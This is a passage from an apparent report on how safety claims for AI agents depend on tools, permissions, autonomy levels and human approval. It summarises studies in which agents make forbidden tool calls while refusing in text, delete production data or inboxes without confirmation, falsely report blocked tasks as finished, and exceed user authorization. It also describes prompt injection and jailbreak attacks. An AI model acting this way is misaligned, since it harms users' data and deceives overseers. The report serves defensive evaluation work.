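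In a study by Cihon and colleagues, three researchers scored the autonomy of ten AutoGen applications. Eight received the highest score for actions, and seven received the highest for never consulting a person. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters reached 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add custom tools or a second framework, so the main settings don't show everything an agent can do. Cihon and colleagues also found it hard to compare approvals, and ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

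The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a proposal closer to what an integrator's security team might use. Its chief executive, Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, sets out six levels and invites comments on them:

- At Level 0, people perform every action.
- At Level 1, a person approves each action.
- At Level 2, a person approves a plan, and the agent carries it out.
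- At Level 3, the agent acts alone within set boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything beyond them to a person.
- At Level 4, it acts across a broad area while people watch for anomalies.
- At Level 5, it can set its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for businesses today.

Two other schemes add a second scale. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps Feng's five roles and grades agency separately: text only (L1), sandboxed tools (L2), read-only access to outside sources (L3), changes that are easy to undo (L4) and changes that are costly to undo (L5). The same model can have agency L3 in one deployment and L5 in another, depending on its database access.

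*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil companies, 2026) grades what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. Reviewers start from the capability grade, which sets the upper limit, and lower the allowed grade until the risk is acceptable. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised (C4), but people supervise it (A3) because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data. Another answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is only allowed to give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed down the well.

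| Scheme | What it measures | Who assigns the grade | Could a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International | Who drives and who takes over | The manufacturer | No, tests can't settle the level |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | An outside certifier | Partly, an AI could play the standby user, but someone must interpret the logs |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Whoever draws up the profile | Not yet, the dimensions lack agreed measurements |
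| Cihon and colleagues | Settings for impact and oversight | Anyone who can read the code | Mostly for standard settings, poorly for custom tools |
| Reavis | How much people approve or supervise | The organisation using the agent | The boundaries, yes; Reavis leaves open how to verify the level |
| Safin and Balta | The user's role, and what the agent can reach and undo | The system's designer | Partly, since access is checkable but the cost of undoing a change needs judgement |
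| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and allowed autonomy | The company's reviewers | No, it depends on what risk the company accepts |

### Two agents at the same level

Suppose the online shop runs two agents every night to investigate failed orders. They use the same model and the same harness code, run their commands in the same kind of container, and never wait for a person. A developer can read their logs and switch them off. One has a key that lets it read the code repository, and it writes a report. The other has the production database password, and it repairs customers' records. The published definitions suggest roughly these grades:

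| Scheme | Read-only agent | Agent with production password |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L5 | L5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy A.4, efficacy E.0 or E.2 | Autonomy A.4, efficacy E.3 or E.4 |
| Cihon and colleagues | Higher for actions and human input, middle for environment | The same |
| Reavis | Level 0 or 4 | Level 4 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy L5, agency L3 | Autonomy L5, agency L5 |
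| Zheng and colleagues | A2 | A4 |

Feng's scale gives both agents the same grade by design, since neither agent's user does more than observe. Code inspection also gives them the same scores, but only because the settings that Cihon and colleagues check don't include credentials, which developers usually keep outside the code.

Some of the other grades are uncertain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign E.0 to an agent that only observes, but E.2 to ChatGPT-3.5 because its answers influence people. The read-only agent's report also influences people, so the agent could get either grade. A live database is hard to place on their grid too, because the agent changes it without human help but it isn't a physical object. On Reavis's scale, the read-only agent is at Level 0 if reading and reporting don't count as acting, and at Level 4 if they do. If the shop lets it post comments on the code, it is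 clearly at Level 4, the same level as an agent that can rewrite customers' records.

Safin and Balta's grades distinguish the two agents most clearly, but they can still miss harm covered by the shop's safety claim, which includes leaks as well as losses. Suppose the shop lets the read-only agent read the live customer database and connect to the internet. Its agency is still L3 because it can't change any records, but it can now send the whole customer table to a stranger, and nobody can undo that leak.

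A safety claim that specifies only an autonomy level must hold for the most dangerous set-up at that level. If C(L) is the set of all set-ups at level L, the claimed ceiling r on the chance of harm must be at least the highest value of P(H | c) over C(L). Suppose the chance of harm per run is one in a million for the read-only agent and one in 500 for the agent with the password. A provider making one claim for all L5 agents could then promise a ceiling no lower than one in 500, which is 2,000 times the read-only agent's risk.

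### The shop's limits as a list

The alternative is to write each limit separately, in a form that a program can test. For the shop's coding agent, the six original conditions and the later one on deployment scripts could read:

1. **Tools:** The database tool accepts only the address of the test database.
2. **Permissions:** The agent's workspace contains no production credentials, and the production database rejects all logins from it.
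3. **Approval steps:** The harness holds every deletion until a named person accepts it.
4. **Network access:** The firewall blocks every outside connection except the one to the model provider.
5. **Memory:** The harness erases the workspace after each session and starts the next from a fixed copy.
6. **Run length:** A timer outside the agent's control stops all work after 120 minutes.
7. **Deployment scripts:** The release system rejects any changed script that a person has not reviewed.

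A test program can try a forbidden login or connection and confirm that it fails. The second limit is the hardest to check, since a scan of the workspace may miss a password in an unusual format. Blocking logins at the database gives some protection if the scan misses one. Reavis wants this kind of enforcement, since a policy against touching production is meaningless if the agent has access and nothing stops it.

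If each of the seven limits either holds or fails, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a five-level scale has to give at least 26 of them the same level. When a test fails, the shop can also use the list to see what to repair, which it can't learn from a change from L3 to L4.

A level can still cover actions that nobody thought to list. The shop lost a live table because its agent edited a deployment script, and the original conditions required approval only for deletions. If they had required approval for every action, as Reavis's Level 1 does, the developer would have had a chance to question the edit. But this would slow the agent down, since a two-hour run may involve hundreds of actions, and people may not keep reading that many requests.

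The shop can also tell from a level how much attention it has to provide. The seven limits don't show whether anyone will notice that the agent has spent an hour on the wrong bug. At L2 a developer works alongside the agent and may well notice, while at L4 probably nobody will until the agent asks for something. Reavis would use the level to decide who must authorise an agent, from a business owner at Level 1 to senior executives at Level 4, and how often to review it, from perhaps once a year to once a week.

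### Levels that change during a run

An agent's autonomy level can change from one action to the next. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector agent that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. At first, an expert approved every email. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers removed that step, and the agent now sends most items by itself, operating at L5. When the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, the item goes to an expert, and the agent is operating at L4.

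Neither autonomy level describes this agent well. A safety claim about it would need to state both levels and the rule for switching between them. It would also need evidence that the confidence score is low when the classifier is wrong, because no expert sees an item that the classifier gets wrong with a high score.

Reavis suggests that an agent might drop automatically from Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident or after unusual behaviour. This would work for the shop only if the harness made the switch and someone was available to approve actions. If the switch happened at two in the morning, the agent might stop halfway through a repair and wait until the office opened.

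A limit on autonomy has to hold at every moment of the run. An agent that spends 119 minutes at L1 and one minute at L5 has a low average level, but it could delete a database table in that one minute.

### Agents that start other agents

Feng and colleagues count any person or AI that makes the initial request as a user. If a main agent gives a task to a sub-agent and approves its actions, the sub-agent is at L4 even though no person is involved. A provider that uses L4 to mean that a person approves the agent's actions therefore has to state this explicitly.

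An agent system's code can make human oversight look broader than it is. Cihon and colleagues describe AutoGen systems in which one agent talks to a person while it runs several others that never do. Someone who searched the code for a human approval setting would find one, although most of the work happened without it. One AutoGen feature can also let a system create sub-agents without limit.

Safin and Balta treat delegation as raising the whole system's autonomy, because a sub-agent does a step that a person would otherwise do. Zheng and colleagues recommend grading the combined system. In their drilling-data example, each sub-agent is at C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose it and start a repair, which puts the combined system at C4.

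A list of limits must also account for agents that start other agents. If each new agent gets its own two-hour timer, an agent can start a successor after 119 minutes, and the work can continue indefinitely. The shop's timer should therefore cover the original assignment and all the work that comes from it. Sub-agents should also get no credential or network connection that the main agent lacks, and no agent should be able to approve another's deletions.

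### Roles and safety

One objection to using levels at all is that they describe what users do, while a safety claim is about harm. In a supporting example from Feng and colleagues, a company's safety framework might treat an L5 agent that earns money by itself as riskier than an L4 agent that can't, even though the risks are similar if the L4 agent needs only one routine approval to do the same thing.

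Evidence from real incidents is limited. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts publicly documented incidents from 2016 to 2026 by how the interaction between agents and people failed. Incidents with highly autonomous agents didn't need a separate category. This may suggest that autonomy doesn't create new kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how often each kind occurs or how much damage it does. Most of the incidents involved agents with low autonomy, and the paper acknowledges that this influenced the categories.

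The objection is right about levels used alone, but many safety claims depend on a person to catch mistakes, and the level shows whether the design gives anyone that job. Koopman argues similarly that because Level 2 cars rely on an attentive driver, the manufacturer has to make sure the driver pays attention. A claim about an L4 agent likewise needs a condition that approvers have the time and knowledge to judge each request. A claim about an L5 agent can't depend on approvals, so it has to depend more on the limits on tools, credentials and network access. Safin and Balta also conclude that an agent with less human correction should have less reach.

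Feng and colleagues would include an autonomy case in a safety case, for example to argue that an L3 agent will consult its user before acting in a high-stakes situation. The Cloud Security Alliance's existing risk assessment similarly combines autonomy with the system's importance, the agent's access permissions and how far damage could spread.

A provider could pair each level with its own limits, much as carmakers pair a level with a design domain. For the shop, the provider might support L5 for an agent that can only read the code repository and has no outside connection except to the model, and L4 for the coding agent under its seven limits. It might support production access only at L1, with a developer approving every command.

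## Whether test results carry over to agents with more tools and network access

A provider that limits its safety claim to listed tools assumes that the tools matter. They determine what an agent can do, since an agent with no payment tool can't pay anyone, but they may also change how well the model follows its rules. If they don't, the provider can test the model once and leave integrators to work out what damage each tool could do. Otherwise, the provider's test result applies only to the tools used in the test.

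### One request, with and without a tool

The simplest experiment is to give a model the same request with and without a tool that could carry it out. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) did this with a simulated bank whose rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum into several transfers. Two models each received 250 requests in three set-ups, for a total of 1,500 runs: as a chatbot without tools, as an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and as an agent whose forbidden transfers were blocked by software.

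One request was to move $2,000 as an internal correction. The chatbot declined and cited the limit. With a working transfer tool, the agent sent $1,000 twice, which the rules also prohibited. These are the shares of runs in which each model made or attempted a forbidden transfer:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 0% |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
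| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Presented as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so for 2 per cent of requests that claimed authority and 18 per cent of arithmetic and emergency requests, so the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly in text is wrong. Mistral's rate for emergency requests was the same with and without tools.

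The experiment compares what a chatbot says with what an agent does, because a chatbot can't make a transfer. It is good evidence that a text-only score can be badly wrong about how an agent behaves, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in current models, since it covers one task and two models that are old by late-2026 standards.

Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 per cent of the arithmetic runs but completed one in 41 per cent. They conclude that guardrails can hide how often a model tries to break the rules. That is plausible, but the completion rate may be exactly half the attempt rate because of how they counted. The figures cover 100 runs, and the design suggests that the software blocked forbidden transfers in half of them.

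### Refusing in text and making the call anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six stronger models in *Mind the GAP* (2026), which is a different paper from the critique of European law with the same title. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each worked as an agent in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and IT infrastructure, with four or five mock tools that returned invented personal data.

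In each field, seven scenarios asked for something forbidden. Five of them used jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around safety training, and two simply asked. Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an integrator gives an agent. One version was neutral, another told the agent to check authorization before any call, and a third told it to call tools proactively. The full experiment had 17,420 usable runs. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call:

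| Model | Neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its text in 266 runs but made a forbidden call anyway in 211 of them (79.3 per cent). The rate was 7.2 per cent for Claude and between 34 and 53 per cent for the other models. The cautious prompt lowered the rates to between 1.0 per cent for Claude and 31.3 per cent for DeepSeek. An integrator that monitored only the agent's replies would have counted all of these runs as refusals.

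The scoring used the agent's final reply, so a model could fetch a patient's records, realise that it shouldn't have, and decline to show them. That is better than publishing the records, but the same sequence with a deletion tool would be no better than an ordinary deletion, because the model would refuse only after deleting the data.

Claude's lead also needs careful interpretation, because under the neutral prompt it made no tool calls in 74 per cent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so doing nothing was the right response. DeepSeek's improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt is stranger, because it made fewer calls of every kind and nobody has explained why.

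Legitimate requests also led to forbidden calls, in 3.8 per cent of runs. In one case, the user wanted to check a single logging setting. DeepSeek retrieved it and then requested the entire configuration, which included secrets.

The effect of the system prompt may be the most awkward result for a provider, because the integrator usually writes that prompt and it doesn't belong to any of the six kinds of condition. A provider that tested GPT-5.2 only with the cautious prompt would have reported 73 per cent, while a customer whose prompt pushed the agent to use its tools would have got 16 per cent with the same tools and permissions. The provider should therefore publish the prompt it used in testing and make the prompt's safety instructions a condition of the claim.

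### What enforcement changed

Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the agents behind a program that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. They counted a leak when a model made a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its reply. Under the neutral prompt, the program reduced leaks by between 6 percentage points for Claude and 31 for GLM. They detected no fall in forbidden attempts, but the experiment could have missed a fall smaller than 10 to 13 points.

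The researchers conclude that enforcement catches bad calls without changing the model's behaviour. The claim that it catches bad calls is well supported, but the test could hardly have shown a change in behaviour, because the agent learned about the rules only when the program blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. Telling the agent about the rules beforehand, or counting what it does after the first block, would make the test more informative. In the researchers' preliminary observations, some models stopped after a block, some tried other tools, and a few reported that they had finished a task that the program had blocked.

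One Claude run shows why a provider should state whether its tests included enforced access controls. In its reasoning, the model identified the request as a jailbreak and committed to proper security practice. It then tried to read four production secrets, arguing that the tools had their own access controls. They did in that run, and the program blocked the calls. An integrator without such controls would have depended on the model deciding not to make the calls.

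### Prompt injection by type of interface

The tests with the bank and the mock tools measured whether models obey rules, while prompt injection tests measure whether an outsider can take over an agent through text it reads. Providers already publish prompt injection results separately for each interface. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, for example, has separate sections for coding, browser use and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface much as a person would.

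Anthropic's September card gives Fable 5.1's results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that draws on 1,804 attacks from public competitions. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1 per cent of computer-use cases, 0.3 per cent of coding cases and none of the cases with other tools. The overall rate of 1.0 per cent would understate the risk for a customer whose agent works through the screen.

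*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives browser figures for slightly older models. Single attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 to 20 per cent of the time in computer use. In browser use, the success rate was 80 per cent without extra safeguards and 7 per cent with them. The two tests may count successes differently, so the browser itself may not account for the whole difference. For Mythos Preview, both figures were below 1 per cent.

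That drop is the main evidence against making safety claims strictly conditional on tools. If attacks almost never work through any interface, a provider has little reason to publish a separate claim for each. Anthropic also reported in July that Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety were in resistance to prompt injection, across all three interfaces.

Coding had looked almost perfectly safe on the fixed set of attacks, but Gray Swan also built an automated attacker that learns from its failures, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26 per cent of its attempts against Fable 5.1. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced that rate to 12.80 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36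 scenarios. Anthropic points out that this test is deliberately harsh, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many tries.

The ranking of models also depended on the attacker. Opus 5, tested with extended thinking, was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the first version (2.68 per cent) but much less robust against the second (90.93 per cent).

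The 9.26 per cent figure is also weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because the cybersecurity classifiers redirected so many requests that the older Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of those that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 directly, and no attack on those succeeded. The online shop's bug-fixing agent might trigger the classifiers much less often, so the figure may not apply to it.

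The newest figures come from *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor's benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 10.0 per cent of cases against Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra and 2.4 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins of error are wide enough that the first two models may be equally robust. PromptArmor built new attacks because older ones no longer worked on the best models, so these figures don't mean that the models have got worse. But a near-zero success rate for last year's attacks isn't a safe basis for claiming that a model will resist this year's.

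### What network access adds

Network access gives an agent more places to send data or do damage, and it also brings in text that strangers wrote. Even a tool that only fetches web pages creates both risks, because the address it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site, and the page that comes back can contain instructions.

Suppose the shop lets its coding agent look up documentation online, and the agent reads 200 pages per run. If one page in 10,000 contains an attack and one attack in 100 leads to a leak, the chance of a leak is about one in 5,000 per run. (These numbers are invented.) This risk alone is twice the provider's ceiling of one in 10,000. The provider could not have detected it in its 30,000 test runs without internet access, because none of them included such a page.

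Even without an attacker, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 cybersecurity test runs with internet access deliberately switched on, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A closed firewall does not keep out all untrusted text. A customer can put instructions in a complaint that the agent reads while investigating a bug, and an already installed software library can contain them in a code comment. A provider whose safety claim assumes no network access should also state who can write the text that the agent reads.

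### Two safe tools that are harmful together

Suppose the shop separately tests two tools, one that lets the agent read private files and one that lets it send messages. Neither test produces a leak. With only the file tool, the agent can read every customer's address but can't send it to anyone, and with only the messaging tool, it can write to anyone but has no private information to pass on.

An agent with one tool for reading customer files and another for sending data outside the company can leak those files because of a single hidden instruction in a support ticket. The agent reads the ticket, opens the customer file as instructed, and sends the contents to the attacker. It can also leak data by accident, for instance by attaching a log full of customer details to a bug report for an outside supplier. The chance of a leak is zero with either tool alone, but the chance with both can't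 be calculated from those two results. Anthropic describes any agent that can both read private data and act for its user as exposed to prompt injection.

Integrators may create such combinations without noticing. Many extend their agents with skills, ready-made packages that add a capability. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) finds that unmodified public skills that are harmless alone can produce malicious behaviour when combined. A marketplace that vets each skill separately could therefore approve every skill in a harmful combination.

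Checking each tool call separately can miss harm that comes from combining calls. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their enforcement program would miss an agent that makes permitted queries to a patient list and a medication database, then combines the results into information it shouldn't reveal. They cite an earlier attack that built harmful sequences out of individually harmless calls and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that bad output from one tool becomes context for the next, so an error or an attack can spread along the chain.

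The shop could instead write a rule about the sequence of actions, so that once the agent has opened customer records, the harness blocks all outside messages until the session ends. This would stop the leak, but it would also block a legitimate email telling a customer that her refund is on its way. The shop would need an exception for messages that contain only the recipient's own data, and that is harder to check than whether a tool is on or off.

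### How far a result extends

Removing tools is the safest change to make to a tested agent, but only claims that a harm is impossible are sure to carry over. If the agent has no way to cause a harm with the tested set of tools, it has none with a subset of them. For example, if it cannot reach the production database, that remains true after some of its tools are removed. A claim that a harm is rare may stop being true, because the model may use the remaining tools differently. The provider would therefore need further tests before saying that the agent with fewer tools leaks data in at most one run in 10,000.

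Test results may not carry over even when a tool is replaced with a similar one. Under the neutral prompt in *Mind the GAP*, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98 per cent of the runs about human resources but only 49 per cent of those about IT infrastructure, although both fields used the same kinds of scenario and a handful of mock data tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models with a tool that fetches one supplied web address, excludes from its conclusions any agent that chooses among tools or takes actions that change something. A provider could show that two tools are similar enough by rerunning a sample of its old tests with the new tool and comparing the results.

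Results for separate tools don't extend to new combinations. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and a twenty-first tool adds 20 more, not counting longer sequences. Few providers could test every pair with thousands of runs each, but they could concentrate on pairs in which one tool reads something private or untrusted and the other sends, pays, deletes or publishes. If a shop gives its coding agent a second tool for reading a test database the agent can already read, a short retest is probably enough. If the shop adds an email tool, it should treat the agent as untested until someone has tried to make it leak private data.

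## Whether permissions and approval steps hold in use

Two of the online shop's seven limits, the approval of deletions and the review of deployment scripts, need a person to make a decision. A test program can confirm that the software waits for that decision, but not that the person reads what they approve, so the shop's safety claim assumes that they do. The claim also assumes that the agent mostly does what the developer asked and no more, because no list of limits covers everything an agent could do with its access. Measurements from 2026 give reason to doubt both assumptions.

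### How often people say yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accept 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

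A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, although people may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5 per cent who allow any shell command and another 43 per cent whose rules have much the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

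Experienced users are also more likely to approve an agent's actions automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with roughly 750 sessions. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it earlier. Either way, a provider whose safety claim assumes an approval step should expect many of its most experienced customers to work without one.

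Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening works only if users notice the problem in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

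### What people catch

To test whether approvers notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command.

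Fatigue explains part of this result. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. But they approved about five in six even at the start, before they had much reason to be tired. They may not have read or understood the command, and the experiment can't separate the two. Sending people fewer requests should help, but that alone probably won't make approval a strong safeguard.

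The testers had no code or customers of their own at stake, so the shop's engineers might well be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing people with auto mode, a product it was about to switch on by default. Auto mode sends each risky action to a classifier instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 per cent), only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 13.6 per cent of all commands, so a safety case that treated the two checks as independent would overstate the protection.

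The shop can calculate what share of harmful requests its approver has to refuse. Let *p* be the chance per run that the agent requests a deletion that would cause the harm in the safety claim, and *c* the share of such requests that the approver refuses. The remaining risk from this route is *p*(1 − *c*). To keep this risk within the ceiling *r*, *c* must be at least 1 − *r*/*p*. If *p* is one in 1,000 (an invented figure) and *r* is one in 10,000, the approver has to refuse at least 90 per cent of these requests. With an approver who refuses 13.6 per cent, the risk is about one in 1,160, more than eight times the ceiling.

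The third condition, that a person approves every deletion, would still hold in all those runs, so the provider should state a catch rate with it. The shop could measure its own rate by occasionally showing its approvers a request that looks dangerous but does nothing, as the vendor did.

### A classifier as the approver

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether to allow the agent's actions instead of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

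Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its user's request, it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the history of the shared code.

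Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work.

The classifier is clearly better than no check and, judging by the planted commands, much better than a typical approver. Anthropic says it is arguably worse than carefully reading every request, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The shop's deployment scripts fall into that category.

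Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. A customer on one of these plans whose safety case relies on a person approving each command could find that commands now run without that approval. Anyone who relies on approval steps should therefore set the mode explicitly in the settings.

### Rules that people write in advance

If people judge requests badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private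 messages.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approval of every action:** 34 participants allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- **Review by a model:** 44 participants decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, after a model had let the other eight through.
- **Rules set in advance:** 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

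| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but this difference is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

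The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant tried to act, and then they usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Everything the assistant tried to do with private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked no useful action. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

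Selection partly explains the higher approval rate in this group, since participants who strongly opposed an action could ban it and never saw the request. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because Yan counted the bans as blocks. Yan also recruited some participants later and put them all in the rules group, but the result was similar without them.

A user who approves an action has arguably authorized it. Someone who accepts $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance, and Yan labelled actions as overreach based on the assigned tasks rather than the participants' wishes. The study is therefore better evidence of how an assignment grows than of harm. But a provider that tested its agent only on the original assignment has no evidence about the larger one, even if the user is happy with each addition.

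People asked to approve every action in Yan's study blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The figures aren't directly comparable because the participants, tasks and stakes were different. Still, Yan's participants were told in everyday words what would happen and should have refused more than a third of the requests, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many good ones. An approval step probably works best when requests are rare and easy to understand.

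Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so an integrator can't use its users' confidence as evidence that an approval step works.

### Agents that go beyond the request

An approval step can stop an action only if the harness is set up to hold that action for approval. For any other action the agent's permissions allow, the safety claim depends on the model's restraint. An instruction to ask first also depends on that restraint. For example, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without doing so.

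Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed what a user asked for. They developed 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of this behavior. Each task has a contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the specific actions that would go beyond it. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

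Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of them, which is the source of the figure attributed to Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon.

Each task puts the agent under some pressure to overstep. Most of the pressures are ordinary. The instruction may not say where to stop, the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority may call a request urgent. Others are malicious, such as a planted command or a forged approval. For 87 pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues changed only the type of pressure:

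| Model | Overstepped, all tasks | Paired tasks, ordinary pressure | Paired tasks, malicious pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All | 19.2% | 23.5% | 17.6% |

All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than in response to planted commands. Developers have worked hard to make models resist planted commands, which may explain the difference. A provider's low figure for prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of how its model will act when an instruction is merely vague.

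The models weren't clearly more careful when more was at stake, either. In 91 other pairs, overstepping caused direct harm, such as lost data or money, in one version and none in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of the harmful versions and 20.8 per cent of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 at high), although it seemed to make GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more.

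The choice of harness also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 per cent of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the tasks in which agents ask may differ from the others. In 68 per cent of the runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked its first question only after the first unauthorized action.

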